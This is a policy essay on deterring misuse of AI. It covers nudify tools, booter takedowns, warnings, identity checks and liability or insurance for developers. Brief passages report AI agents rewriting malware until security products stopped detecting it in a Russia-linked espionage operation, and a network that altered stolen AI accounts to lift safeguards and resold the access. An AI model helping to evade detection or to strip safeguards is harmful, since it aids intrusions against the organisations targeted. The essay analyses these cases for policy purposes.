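Since May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, along with any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists messaging and image-sharing services among those covered. The FTC can penalise platforms that fail to comply. The removal duty limits the harm users do by threatening companies with penalties, so it works just as well when the user is a 14-year-old who does not fear punishment.

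The duty to remove images on request can take effect too late, because a girl must first learn that the image exists, find it and send a request, and by then her whole year group may have seen it. The duty applies to identical copies, but not to slightly altered ones, email or pictures that students have saved on their own phones. It is most useful for keeping an image from circulating for years.

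### Removing the tool

Taking nudify tools offline would stop even a teenager who doesn't care about penalties. (A later section covers why the companies behind these tools are hard to punish.) Teenagers might switch to another tool, though, and the history of booters gives some idea of how much switching to expect.

In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline. Collier and colleagues found that attacks then stayed 27% to 37% below the expected level for ten weeks. Closing a single large booter earlier that year had an effect for only a few weeks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that attacks recovered about six weeks after the first of two more recent waves of takedowns, and that the second wave, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect.

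One of the longest-lasting effects came when the online forum HackForums banned booter advertisements in 2016. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks, although the booters were still running. The equivalent for nudify tools would be to remove them from app stores, search results and advertising. That probably matters more for a curious 14-year-old, who may try whatever comes up first, than for a determined adult. But booter users pay for attacks repeatedly, while a boy with a nudify tool can do serious harm in one evening, so delaying him by a few weeks helps only if he loses interest in the meantime.

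### Refusals by default

General-purpose image generators can refuse to undress a real person, whoever asks. This is among the easiest uses of AI to restrict, since hardly anyone has a good reason to make a fake nude of someone without their consent. A refusal is immediate, so it works even on teenagers who give little weight to later consequences. But it doesn't stop anyone who finds a dedicated nudify tool, which is built to fulfil such requests. Both refusals and the removal of these tools are therefore needed. If the well-known generators refuse and nudify tools are hard to find, an impulsive user has no easy way to make the image.

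Refusals are less effective against computer crime. A program that logs in to an account automatically is useful to a thief and to a student testing their own website, and their requests can look the same. A chatbot can refuse to attack a named company but still explain an error message in code whose purpose it can't see. Blocking all such help for teenagers would also deny it to those who might become security professionals.

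### Age checks

Age assurance means establishing how old a user is. A service can inspect an identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the face, or infer it from how the person writes and what they ask about. Requiring documents excludes people who don't have them and creates a store of sensitive data. Estimates make mistakes near the age limit, where accuracy matters most.

Suppose a service estimates users' ages from their faces, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. If it admits everyone who looks at least 18, about 23% of 15-year-olds will get in. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts that to less than 1%, but 77% of 22-year-olds will then have to prove their age another way. A teenager can also borrow an older brother's account. When Britain began requiring strong age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, downloads of virtual private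 networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply.

Age checks are the wrong control for nudify tools, because adults should not be able to make these images of children either. They make more sense for abilities that are acceptable for adults but too risky for children. OpenAI's limits on weapons information for teenagers, for example, depend on knowing which users are teenagers. Age checks also let a company respond more gently to a young user, such as by messaging a parent, where it would close an adult's account.

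### School rules and teaching

Schools can explain the rule before anyone breaks it and respond within days when someone does, neither of which courts can do well. Sameer Hinduja, who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, recommends that schools update their policies on deepfakes and explain them better, so that students don't think the staff are oblivious. Education Week (2026) reported that at one school an associate principal handles every report, and that the usual instructions are not to save or share the image. Those instructions limit the harm even when the offender is unknown.

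Many schools are not ready to do this. Survey results in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) show that many educators know little about the risk. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes a high school where students had "undressed" about seven classmates. The administrators did not report it and put a staff member who was herself a victim in charge of the investigation. The police heard about it from three parents.

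A school that ignores a report removes the most promising form of deterrence for this age group. However, the evidence for school action is mostly indirect. It rests on general findings about the certainty and speed of consequences, and no trial has compared deepfake offences at schools with and without a clear policy. A duty to call the police could discourage a victim from reporting if they want the images removed but do not want a classmate arrested.

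### Warnings at the moment of the act

When a warning appears while someone is searching for an illegal tool, they don't have to remember it later and need little foresight to heed it. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements told young users that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the slope of the trend line was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, practically flat. British attacks began rising again a few months after the campaign ended.

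Booter users tell one another that the attacks are harmless and more or less legal. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked more by contradicting this just as newcomers were deciding whether to buy than by making users fear arrest. If so, deterrence had been failing because newcomers did not know the rule, and that is easy to correct.

A follow-up study had disappointing results. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven similar campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They measured how attacks changed in each country during its campaign and subtracted the change in similar countries without one. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones.

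One explanation is that the British adverts were not the whole cause. The NCA was also visiting suspected users at home and running workshops for them, and Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, or the combination, may have produced the effect. The British adverts also reached few people at first, with about 12,700 views and 517 clicks in January 2018. The later study could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Its estimate for Denmark, a 27% fall, was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Both studies counted attacks on victims in a given country, although the adverts reached potential attackers there. In one leaked set of booter records, just under half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands.

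Police forces have kept using search adverts to deter young people. A European operation in April 2026 against booters (DDoS-for-hire services), which targeted 75,000 users, included such adverts, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The adverts cost little, so even a small effect could justify them. Search engines could show similar warnings to people looking for nudify tools, and AI companies could add one to a refusal. It is harder to predict whether these warnings would work. A boy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph probably knows that she would object, but he may not know that he could face 59 felony counts.

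### Diversion

Diversion moves a young offender away from further crime without a conviction, often by offering something better to do. The NCA's Cyber Choices programme combines warnings with legal ways to use the same skills, and a Dutch programme called Hack_Right does the same for young hackers. Police can intervene before a serious offence. In 2015 British officers visited about 50 people who had registered with one booter, although registering was not a crime. The NCA has since run fake booters that collect visitors' details, as it disclosed in *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023). It told users of one fake booter to expect contact from the police.

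A home visit shows a teenager that police have noticed what they are doing, long before any court could. This raises the perceived chance of getting caught without adding a severe penalty, as the research on young offenders favours. But the best evidence for the visits is the same flat British trend that might be due to the adverts. "Scared Straight" also seemed sensible until researchers tested it and found that it didn't work, so police should assign some visits at random and compare later offending with and without a visit.

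Diversion suits a bored hacker better than a boy who has humiliated dozens of girls. Some schools try restorative conversations, in which the offender hears from the people he harmed. In Lancaster, many victims asked for the toughest sentence. Their wish for justice is a reason to punish even where punishment deters few other boys. A programme that spares the offender a record has to take that wish into account.

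### Making parents pay

Most American states let victims recover some damages from the parents of a child who deliberately causes harm, often up to a fixed limit. Criminal liability is rarer. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted both parents of a teenage school shooter of involuntary manslaughter, but the parents had given their son access to a gun and ignored clear signs of danger.

Under gatekeeper liability, the law can threaten a parent when it can't threaten the child, and parents have some control over phones and payment cards. That control is limited, because a 14-year-old can make a fake nude in a few minutes in a bedroom or on a friend's phone, and few parents know what a nudify tool is. Parents already have strong reasons to prevent this, and the poorest could not pay. Researchers have found little direct evidence that parental liability reduces juvenile crime. It is easier to justify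 as a way to compensate victims, since few 16-year-olds could pay $12,000 themselves.

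## Users who cannot be identified or reached

Classmates could usually name the boys behind the fake nude images, but an AI company often has only a user's email address, a payment card that may be stolen, and an internet address that a virtual private network can disguise. Attribution means establishing who did something, well enough to act against them. Without it, a court has nobody to punish, and even a user who has been identified may be beyond the court's reach.

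People often confuse three situations that need different remedies. The user may be unknown. The user may be known but live where no court will act. Or the user may work for a government or be protected by one, so the state best placed to punish them does not want to.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, includes examples of both unidentified and unreachable users. It identifies one data thief only by online aliases, but the thief had carelessly exposed the address of one of their own servers, the kind of mistake that can lead police to a suspect. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes two undergraduates in China who had Claude search for unknown flaws in software and equipment and got more than a dozen possible finds in a month. China does not extradite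 its citizens, so an American court could not try the students unless they traveled. Other users in Anthropic's report appear to be Russian spies. Better logs might help catch the thief but would make little difference to the students or the spies.

### How a small chance of punishment defeats the threat

Suppose a fraudster gains £500 from each fraud and has a one in 1,000 chance of being punished for it. For the expected penalty to equal the gain, the penalty must be as bad for the fraudster as losing £500,000. If the fraudster would pay £50,000 to avoid each year in prison, that means a ten-year sentence for stealing £500, which no decent court would impose. If the chance of punishment were one in 20, a penalty equivalent to losing £10,000 would be enough.

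One in 1,000 is a realistic figure. The table uses charges and recorded offences from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, and the Office for National Statistics' survey estimates of all incidents, reported or not.

| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Computer misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offences | 55,576 | 1,225,778 |
| Offences that led to a charge or summons | 61 | 5,530 |
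| Recorded offences per charge | 911 | 222 |
| Incidents estimated from the survey | 692,000 | 4.2 million |
| Estimated incidents per charge | about 11,300 | about 760 |

These ratios are rough because some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years, the survey and the police count slightly different things, and London's police had trouble submitting their data, so the number of charges may rise. Not every charge leads to a conviction, either. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between these crimes and others. For crimes with a direct victim, such as theft and assault, 6.3% of offences recorded that year led to a charge, or about one in 16. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 7.3% for the following year, but leaves out fraud and computer misuse because the police were changing their reporting system.

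The Home Office does not count crimes committed with AI separately. The Cyber Helpline, a charity that supports victims, estimates that one in 1,000 cases of computer misuse and fraud leads to a charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*.

A repeat offender is more likely to be charged than these figures suggest. Someone who commits 200 frauds, each with an independent one in 222 chance of a charge, has a 59% chance of being charged at least once. But at £500 per fraud, the offender has also made £100,000, so the threat is no stronger relative to the gain unless the court punishes the whole series.

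Even when police have a suspect, they often cannot bring a charge. That year they closed 3,190 computer-misuse cases without identifying anyone. They closed another 916 in which they had a suspect but lacked the evidence or the victim's support to go further, which is 15 such cases for every one that led to a charge. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work from overseas and leave little tangible evidence, and that police forces receive a fraud case only when there is a viable lead.

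### Anonymous visitors who stop at a warning

If everyone knew these odds and acted on them, threats would deter almost no anonymous users. Experiments suggest that warning messages can still deter many people, at least for now.

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When men aged 18 to 32 tried to visit it, the researchers randomly assigned them, 528 in all, to one of three groups. Of those sent straight to the landing page, 60% tried to enter the site. Of those who first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, 43% tried to enter. Of those who saw the same warning with an animation, 38% tried, but the difference between the two warnings is small enough to be chance.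 The text warning therefore cut attempts by more than a quarter, although nothing had made the visitors easier to trace.

In an earlier experiment, several of the same researchers randomly assigned 419 people seeking a "barely legal" pornography site to one of five conditions (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*). The site stood in for child abuse material, which the researchers could not offer. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's reviewing service, covers both experiments and rates such warnings "Effective".

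These experiments are better designed than the studies of police adverts about booters, because the researchers chose at random who saw a warning. But they don't show why the warnings worked. In the 2022 experiment no group saw a neutral message, so the extra page may have discouraged some men whatever it said. Others may have learned that the act was illegal, or wondered whether someone was watching. The researchers also measured attempts to enter only one site, and a man who turned back could have gone to another.

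Some anonymous users can therefore be deterred, and a similar warning from an AI company would probably stop some casual users. But 38% still clicked through the animated warning, so a warning cannot replace a refusal. Professional fraudsters would also learn nothing new from a warning that fraud is illegal.

### Naming the members of Storm-2139

Microsoft tried to make the threat more credible by identifying members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' login details exposed online and used them to get into accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

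In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. A company can bring a civil suit without a prosecutor and before it knows the defendants' names. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the defendants' network relied on. After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members of the network speculated about who the defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Some posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs online.

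In February Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer members of the group to police in the United States and abroad, and that it wanted to deter others.

Microsoft took the members' reaction as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction suggests they feared exposure, and a network whose members inform on each other is harder to run. But Microsoft gave no figures on whether misuse of stolen AI accounts fell afterwards. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end".

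Naming affects each defendant differently. The defendant in Britain has the most to fear, because Britain has an extradition treaty with the United States and its courts cooperate with American ones. The United States has no such treaty with Iran, but the defendant there may still lose a job offer or avoid foreign travel, since anyone can now find the name. Nagin gives considerable weight to such informal consequences in explaining why arrest deters. They are much milder than a prison sentence, though, and someone whose friends admire the hacking may not mind being named at all.

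Seizing the website did not depend on deterring anyone. One tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy server that passed requests from more than 3,500 users through stolen accounts. Suing all of them would be impractical, but they depended on a few suppliers, and closing a supplier cuts off its customers wherever they live. How long they stay cut off depends on how soon another supplier appears, as it did with booters.

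### When the user works for a state

In September 2026 Anthropic described an espionage operation, which it calls GTG-20006, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators' methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The operators used Claude at every stage. AI agents registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took over the internet settings of hotel Wi-Fi suppliers so they could infect guests' devices.

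Russia is unlikely to punish people for spying on its behalf, and may promote them. A foreign indictment can stop them from travelling, but an intelligence officer may accept that as part of the job. Other governments can threaten Russia itself, for example with sanctions, but an AI company cannot. Anthropic could only disrupt the operation, improve its safeguards and share what it knew, and by then the group had already stolen a great deal.

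Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards against it. That is encouraging, but the attackers may have found the weaker models good enough.

The case also shows why attribution is getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government's involvement. Anthropic says they no longer can, because a lone political activist with stolen API keys (codes that let software use somebody's account) ran a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Tracing a stolen key leads investigators to the victim of the theft.

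Account bans are weak against an organisation with money. According to Otto, Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models. It puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is fewer than 900 per account. Closing 100 of the accounts would have cut the operators' capacity by about 3%.

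### What identity checks require

AI companies now mostly reserve strict identity checks for abilities that could do serious damage, and hire specialist firms to carry them out.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for identification in a few situations, such as when a user wants certain capabilities. The user must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, and may disclose them in response to valid legal demands. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that checks on some consumer accounts began in April 2026.

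Cybersecurity tools have the strictest checks, since the same answer can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red, at which its models refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI says an individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves its holder is the one signing in and whose secret code nobody can copy. Users need Red for reduced refusals on Astra. An organisation that wants the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval and must connect from an internet address that OpenAI has listed in advance.

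Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, but only one, Defense Access, is open to individuals. Applicants describe their security work and confirm they have the required security controls. Ordinary tasks, such as reviewing code or patching known flaws, need no approval.

OpenAI approves only organisations for trusted access in biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of the applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff and report any misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. The programme keeps out people OpenAI cannot identify. It also gives universities and drug companies, which have money and reputations to lose,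 a reason to supervise their scientists. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, is also open only to eligible organisations.

Cloud computing companies, which rent out the machines that run AI, may ask an ordinary customer for only a payment card and a phone number. These show that somebody can pay, but not who will use the machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models, but this was still a proposal in 2025. Such a rule would matter most for users who rent machines to run their own models, because no AI company sees what they do.

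### Privacy, exclusion and stolen identities

Identity checks can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A journalist investigating a government's spyware may need help to analyse it but not want to leave any record that the government could demand. Stored identity documents also attract thieves, and users cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

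Limiting identity checks to a chatbot's most dangerous abilities would address much of the privacy concern, since most people could still use it without showing a passport. Deleting the documents after each check would better protect users such as journalists, but the police would then have nothing to request if an approved user later committed a crime.

The rules also exclude many legitimate users. Daybreak is not available in every region and rejects 17-year-olds, however talented. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents, which may be all that a recent migrant has. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also admits that it removed some approved users' access because of a technical error, and that they had to reapply. A user who had had access since April writes in a post on OpenAI's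 forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, that they moved to a new account at the support team's suggestion, passed the identity check and were still refused.

These refusals can leave other people less safe. An independent researcher who cannot test a widely used program may miss a flaw that a criminal later finds. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Companies have reason to keep some details secret, because a full explanation of each refusal would teach impostors what to change, but this does not justify refusing all review. A person at the company could review new evidence without revealing how the system works, and a university or professional body could vouch for people whose documents don't meet the company's requirements.

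Criminals can borrow, buy or steal an approved identity. Storm-2139 used real customers' accounts, and in another case Anthropic found that an attacker used one stolen API key for about three weeks. Hardware keys stop a thief who has only a password, but not an approved user who lends out the account or an attacker who has taken control of the user's computer.

Even an honest account holder may be passing on requests from someone else. Otto reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. One of those customers was probably affiliated with China's army. Anthropic would not have learned who was asking, however carefully it had checked the account holder.

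Identity checks still make misuse more expensive, which makes them a reasonable control for unknown users with little money but a poor one for states. Biometric Update reported that when OpenAI introduced checks for organisations in 2025, it let each identity document verify only one organisation every 90 days. If a usable stolen identity cost $100, replacing one banned account would be a nuisance to a petty fraudster who used to do it for free. Opening 3,500 accounts would cost $350,000, which a large company or an intelligence service could afford.

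### Open-weight models

People can run an open-weight model at home without proving their identity, and no company logs what they do with it. If someone uses the model to commit fraud, investigators can still trace the crime through the fraudster's contact with the victim and the payment, but they lose any evidence that an AI company's records would have provided.

A developer can ask for names before allowing a download, but the check protects the model only until one person shares a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later the weights were circulating publicly.

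The most useful decisions therefore come before release. A developer can test the model with its safeguards removed, and keep the weights private if that version gives serious help with a weapon. It can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than refusal training, although a user might be able to supply some of the missing information. It can also offer the model through its own service first and see how people misuse it. All three measures can hinder researchers and small companies, which rely on open models they can study and adapt.

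After a model's weights are released, some control remains over people who do not own powerful computers. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can verify customers and run classifiers as a developer would. Someone who runs a smaller model on a laptop avoids the hosting company's controls as well as the developer's.

Defences outside the model work against all these users, whether they are unknown, abroad or employed by a government. The Russian group got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into approving a sign-in for a device it controlled. An organisation can switch off that type of sign-in for staff who do not need it, without knowing who sent the message or which model wrote it.

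## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company can be easy to identify and still be hard to deter, because a court can't take more from it than it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages or fines a court could impose. Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In AI, the problem arises with small operators of abusive tools, who can't pay for the harm their customers do every week. It also arises with the largest developers, who could pay for almost any harm short of a catastrophe.

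### How limited assets weaken a threat

Let A be a firm's assets, H the harm it might do and p the probability of that harm. Even if the firm is certain to be caught and held liable, it expects to lose at most

p × (the smaller of A and H).

Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, making it worse costs the firm nothing.

In one of Shavell's examples, an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the act is undesirable. If the law imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50. A person with 400 expects to lose 40 and goes ahead. But if the law always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50, because losing 50 cancels the gain.

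The same arithmetic applies to precautions. Imagine a developer with $2 billion in assets whose models have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Better security would halve that chance and cost $50 million a year. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but reduce the developer's expected liability only from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. With assets of $10 billion, the reduction in liability would just cover the cost. Under a negligence rule, assets of $5 billion would be enough, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing if an accident happened anyway.

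*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in environmental law. It cites a study by the economists Ringleb and Wiggins, who estimated that firms' attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Owners therefore have some choice over how much a firm owns. They can pay the profits out to themselves, or put a dangerous activity, such as running an AI agent, into a separate company that owns very little.

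Limited assets can also lead a firm to take more care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, the money it saved by skipping precautions would go to the victims anyway, so precautions cost the owners less than they seem to. But as Trout points out, this effect is small when an accident is very unlikely, so it does not help much with catastrophes.

### Nudify operators

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop.

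That is a small sum even for this business. Indicator, the publication that mapped the school cases, estimated in July 2025 that 85 nudify sites together might be making as much as $36 million a year, or about $420,000 each. US federal law lets victims of child sexual abuse images claim $150,000 each without proving their losses. Three successful claims would exceed the average site's annual revenue, and the prospect of further claims would add little deterrence.

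Some operators are also hard to find. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that a classmate had used to make a fake nude of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it. If she wins, her lawyers will still have to find assets in a country that enforces the judgment before she receives any money.

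Larger fines would not help if the operator cannot pay them. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the European Union added a ban on "nudifier" apps to its AI Act in July 2026, and fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Compulsory insurance would not work either, because insurers do not cover harm that a customer causes deliberately. A ban is still useful because it makes clear to the operator's suppliers that the product is illegal.

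### App stores, hosts and payment firms

A nudify site needs other companies to host it, sign in its users, advertise it and take payments. These gatekeepers are rich and easy to find. They also meet Kraakman's conditions better than a chatbot company does, because they can recognise a tool advertised for undressing women much more easily than a chatbot company can recognise a fraudster's polite request for a letter.

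Many of them have nonetheless served nudify operators. Of the 85 sites that Indicator studied, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let users sign in through Google. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The group estimated the apps' combined revenue at $117 million, though some of them have other uses, so not all of that came from abuse. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the report. App stores take a commission on sales, which gives them a financial reason not to screen such apps strictly.

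Advertising platforms can refuse to promote nudify apps, but operators try to get around the refusals. Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, in June 2025 because its advertisements for the apps kept reappearing on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed them.

Payment firms may have the most influence. When Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the pornography site Pornhub in December 2020, the site took down most of its videos within days because it couldn't show who had uploaded them. A newspaper investigation had also put pressure on the site. Losing a supplier can also close a site. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for fake celebrity pornography, shut down in May 2025 and blamed the loss of a critical service provider. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general urged payment companies to do more to keep sellers of such images off their systems.

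Some operators will switch to cryptocurrency, and an adult with a good computer can run an open-weight image model at home without paying anyone. Blocking card payments works better against an impatient 14-year-old with a parent's card. It can also hurt lawful businesses. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, many of them legal, after pressure from payment companies. A legal duty on payment firms should therefore name nudify tools specifically, so that the firms don't avoid all sexual content.

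### Whether frontier developers could pay

Whether frontier developers could pay for a disaster depends mainly on its size. Trout considers a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid that much, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors did not panic. The startups' finances have changed quickly since then. By September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, three times the figure Trout used.

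Trout previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but concluded from this exercise that other pressures matter more. Companies race for a market they expect to be enormous, competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and the founders most willing to push ahead are probably those who most underestimate the danger.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, as a reference point for AI disasters. No AI company could pay that much. A company worth $300 billion that ran a one in 1,000 risk of such a disaster would create $16 billion of expected harm but face at most $300 million of expected liability, less than 2% of that harm.

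In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". These include human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, after which nobody could sue. They also include the deaths of a million people, which at $10 million a life would come to $10 trillion.

Trout and Friedman therefore disagree less than they appear to. The richest developers can pay for a disaster on the scale of a major hurricane, but none can pay for a severe pandemic. The remaining dispute is about how much this limit affects developers' behaviour. A company that would be ruined by a $300 billion claim has a strong reason to avoid one, even if it would not care whether the claim was for $300 billion or $16 trillion. But that reason is far too weak if the larger disaster is the one the company is most likely to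 cause.

### Fines, licences and minimum assets

The remedies differ in what a developer faces before any disaster and in who pays if the damage exceeds its assets.

| Remedy | What the developer faces beforehand | Who pays beyond the developer's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Act-based fines | A penalty for skipping a precaution | Nobody |
| Licensing | Refusal of permission to operate | Nobody |
| Minimum assets | A duty to keep money in the company | Nobody |
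| Compulsory insurance | A premium | The insurer, up to a limit |
| Punitive damages | Extra damages after a smaller accident | Nobody |
| Joint liability | Pressure from other developers | Other developers |
| Government indemnity | A fee for each training run | The government |

An act-based fine would deter the developer with $2 billion. If it were certain to be fined $100 million for going without the better security, it could easily afford the fine but would lose more than the $50 million it saved. The $1 million maximum for a first violation of the state frontier laws would be too small. But a regulator must know which precautions matter. If it requires the wrong ones, the developer will pay for them and neglect the rest, and AI changes so quickly that even a good list may soon be out of date.

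Licensing works even when a firm owns very little, but a licensing authority needs at least as much expertise as one that imposes fines, and its mistakes can stop useful work. Some legislators would therefore rely on licensed private verifiers, much as Ball suggests. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire such verifiers to audit their risk management. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers.

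In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) sees an obvious conflict of interest, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly shopped for the rating agency that would approve their securities. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but that would require the expertise it had hoped verifiers would provide.

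A minimum asset rule is simpler to enforce, since officials need to understand only the company's accounts. If the developer in the example had to keep $10 billion in the company, it would have enough to lose that it would buy the better security. The rule would also exclude startups, however careful they were, and so protect the largest companies from competition. Trout doubts that it would change much at those companies, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave no differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

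### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, $20 billion of cover for the developer in the example would cost about $200 million a year without the better security and $100 million with it. The developer would then spend $50 million on security to save $100 million on its premium.

The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premium is $200 million and the firm expects to lose only $20 million a year without insurance. Its creditors and victims bear the rest of the losses. The law therefore has to require the firm to buy it.

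The incentive depends on whether the insurer can see what the developer does. If the premium is the same with or without the better security, the developer saves nothing by buying that security, and has less reason to buy it than when it had $2 billion of its own at risk. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay for the losses. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's work and refusing claims that result from recklessness. Even a crude premium does some good if it rises with the amount of risky activity.

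The best evidence in favour comes from oil and gas drillers in Texas. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who found that about 5% of producers left the market when the state began to enforce a requirement for drillers to carry a bond or insurance. Those that left were mostly small firms, and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution from the remaining firms fell sharply. But drilling is well understood, and an insurer can price the risk of a leaking well more easily than the risk of a new AI model.

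Weil argues that insurers would make better verifiers than hired auditors, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer loses its own money. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would not need a history of disasters to start, as they did not have one when they first covered satellites and nuclear reactors. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that required insurance probably will not work without liability, since a company that nobody can successfully sue has nothing to insure.

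Many proposals would combine compulsory insurance with strict liability. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that this combination could leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

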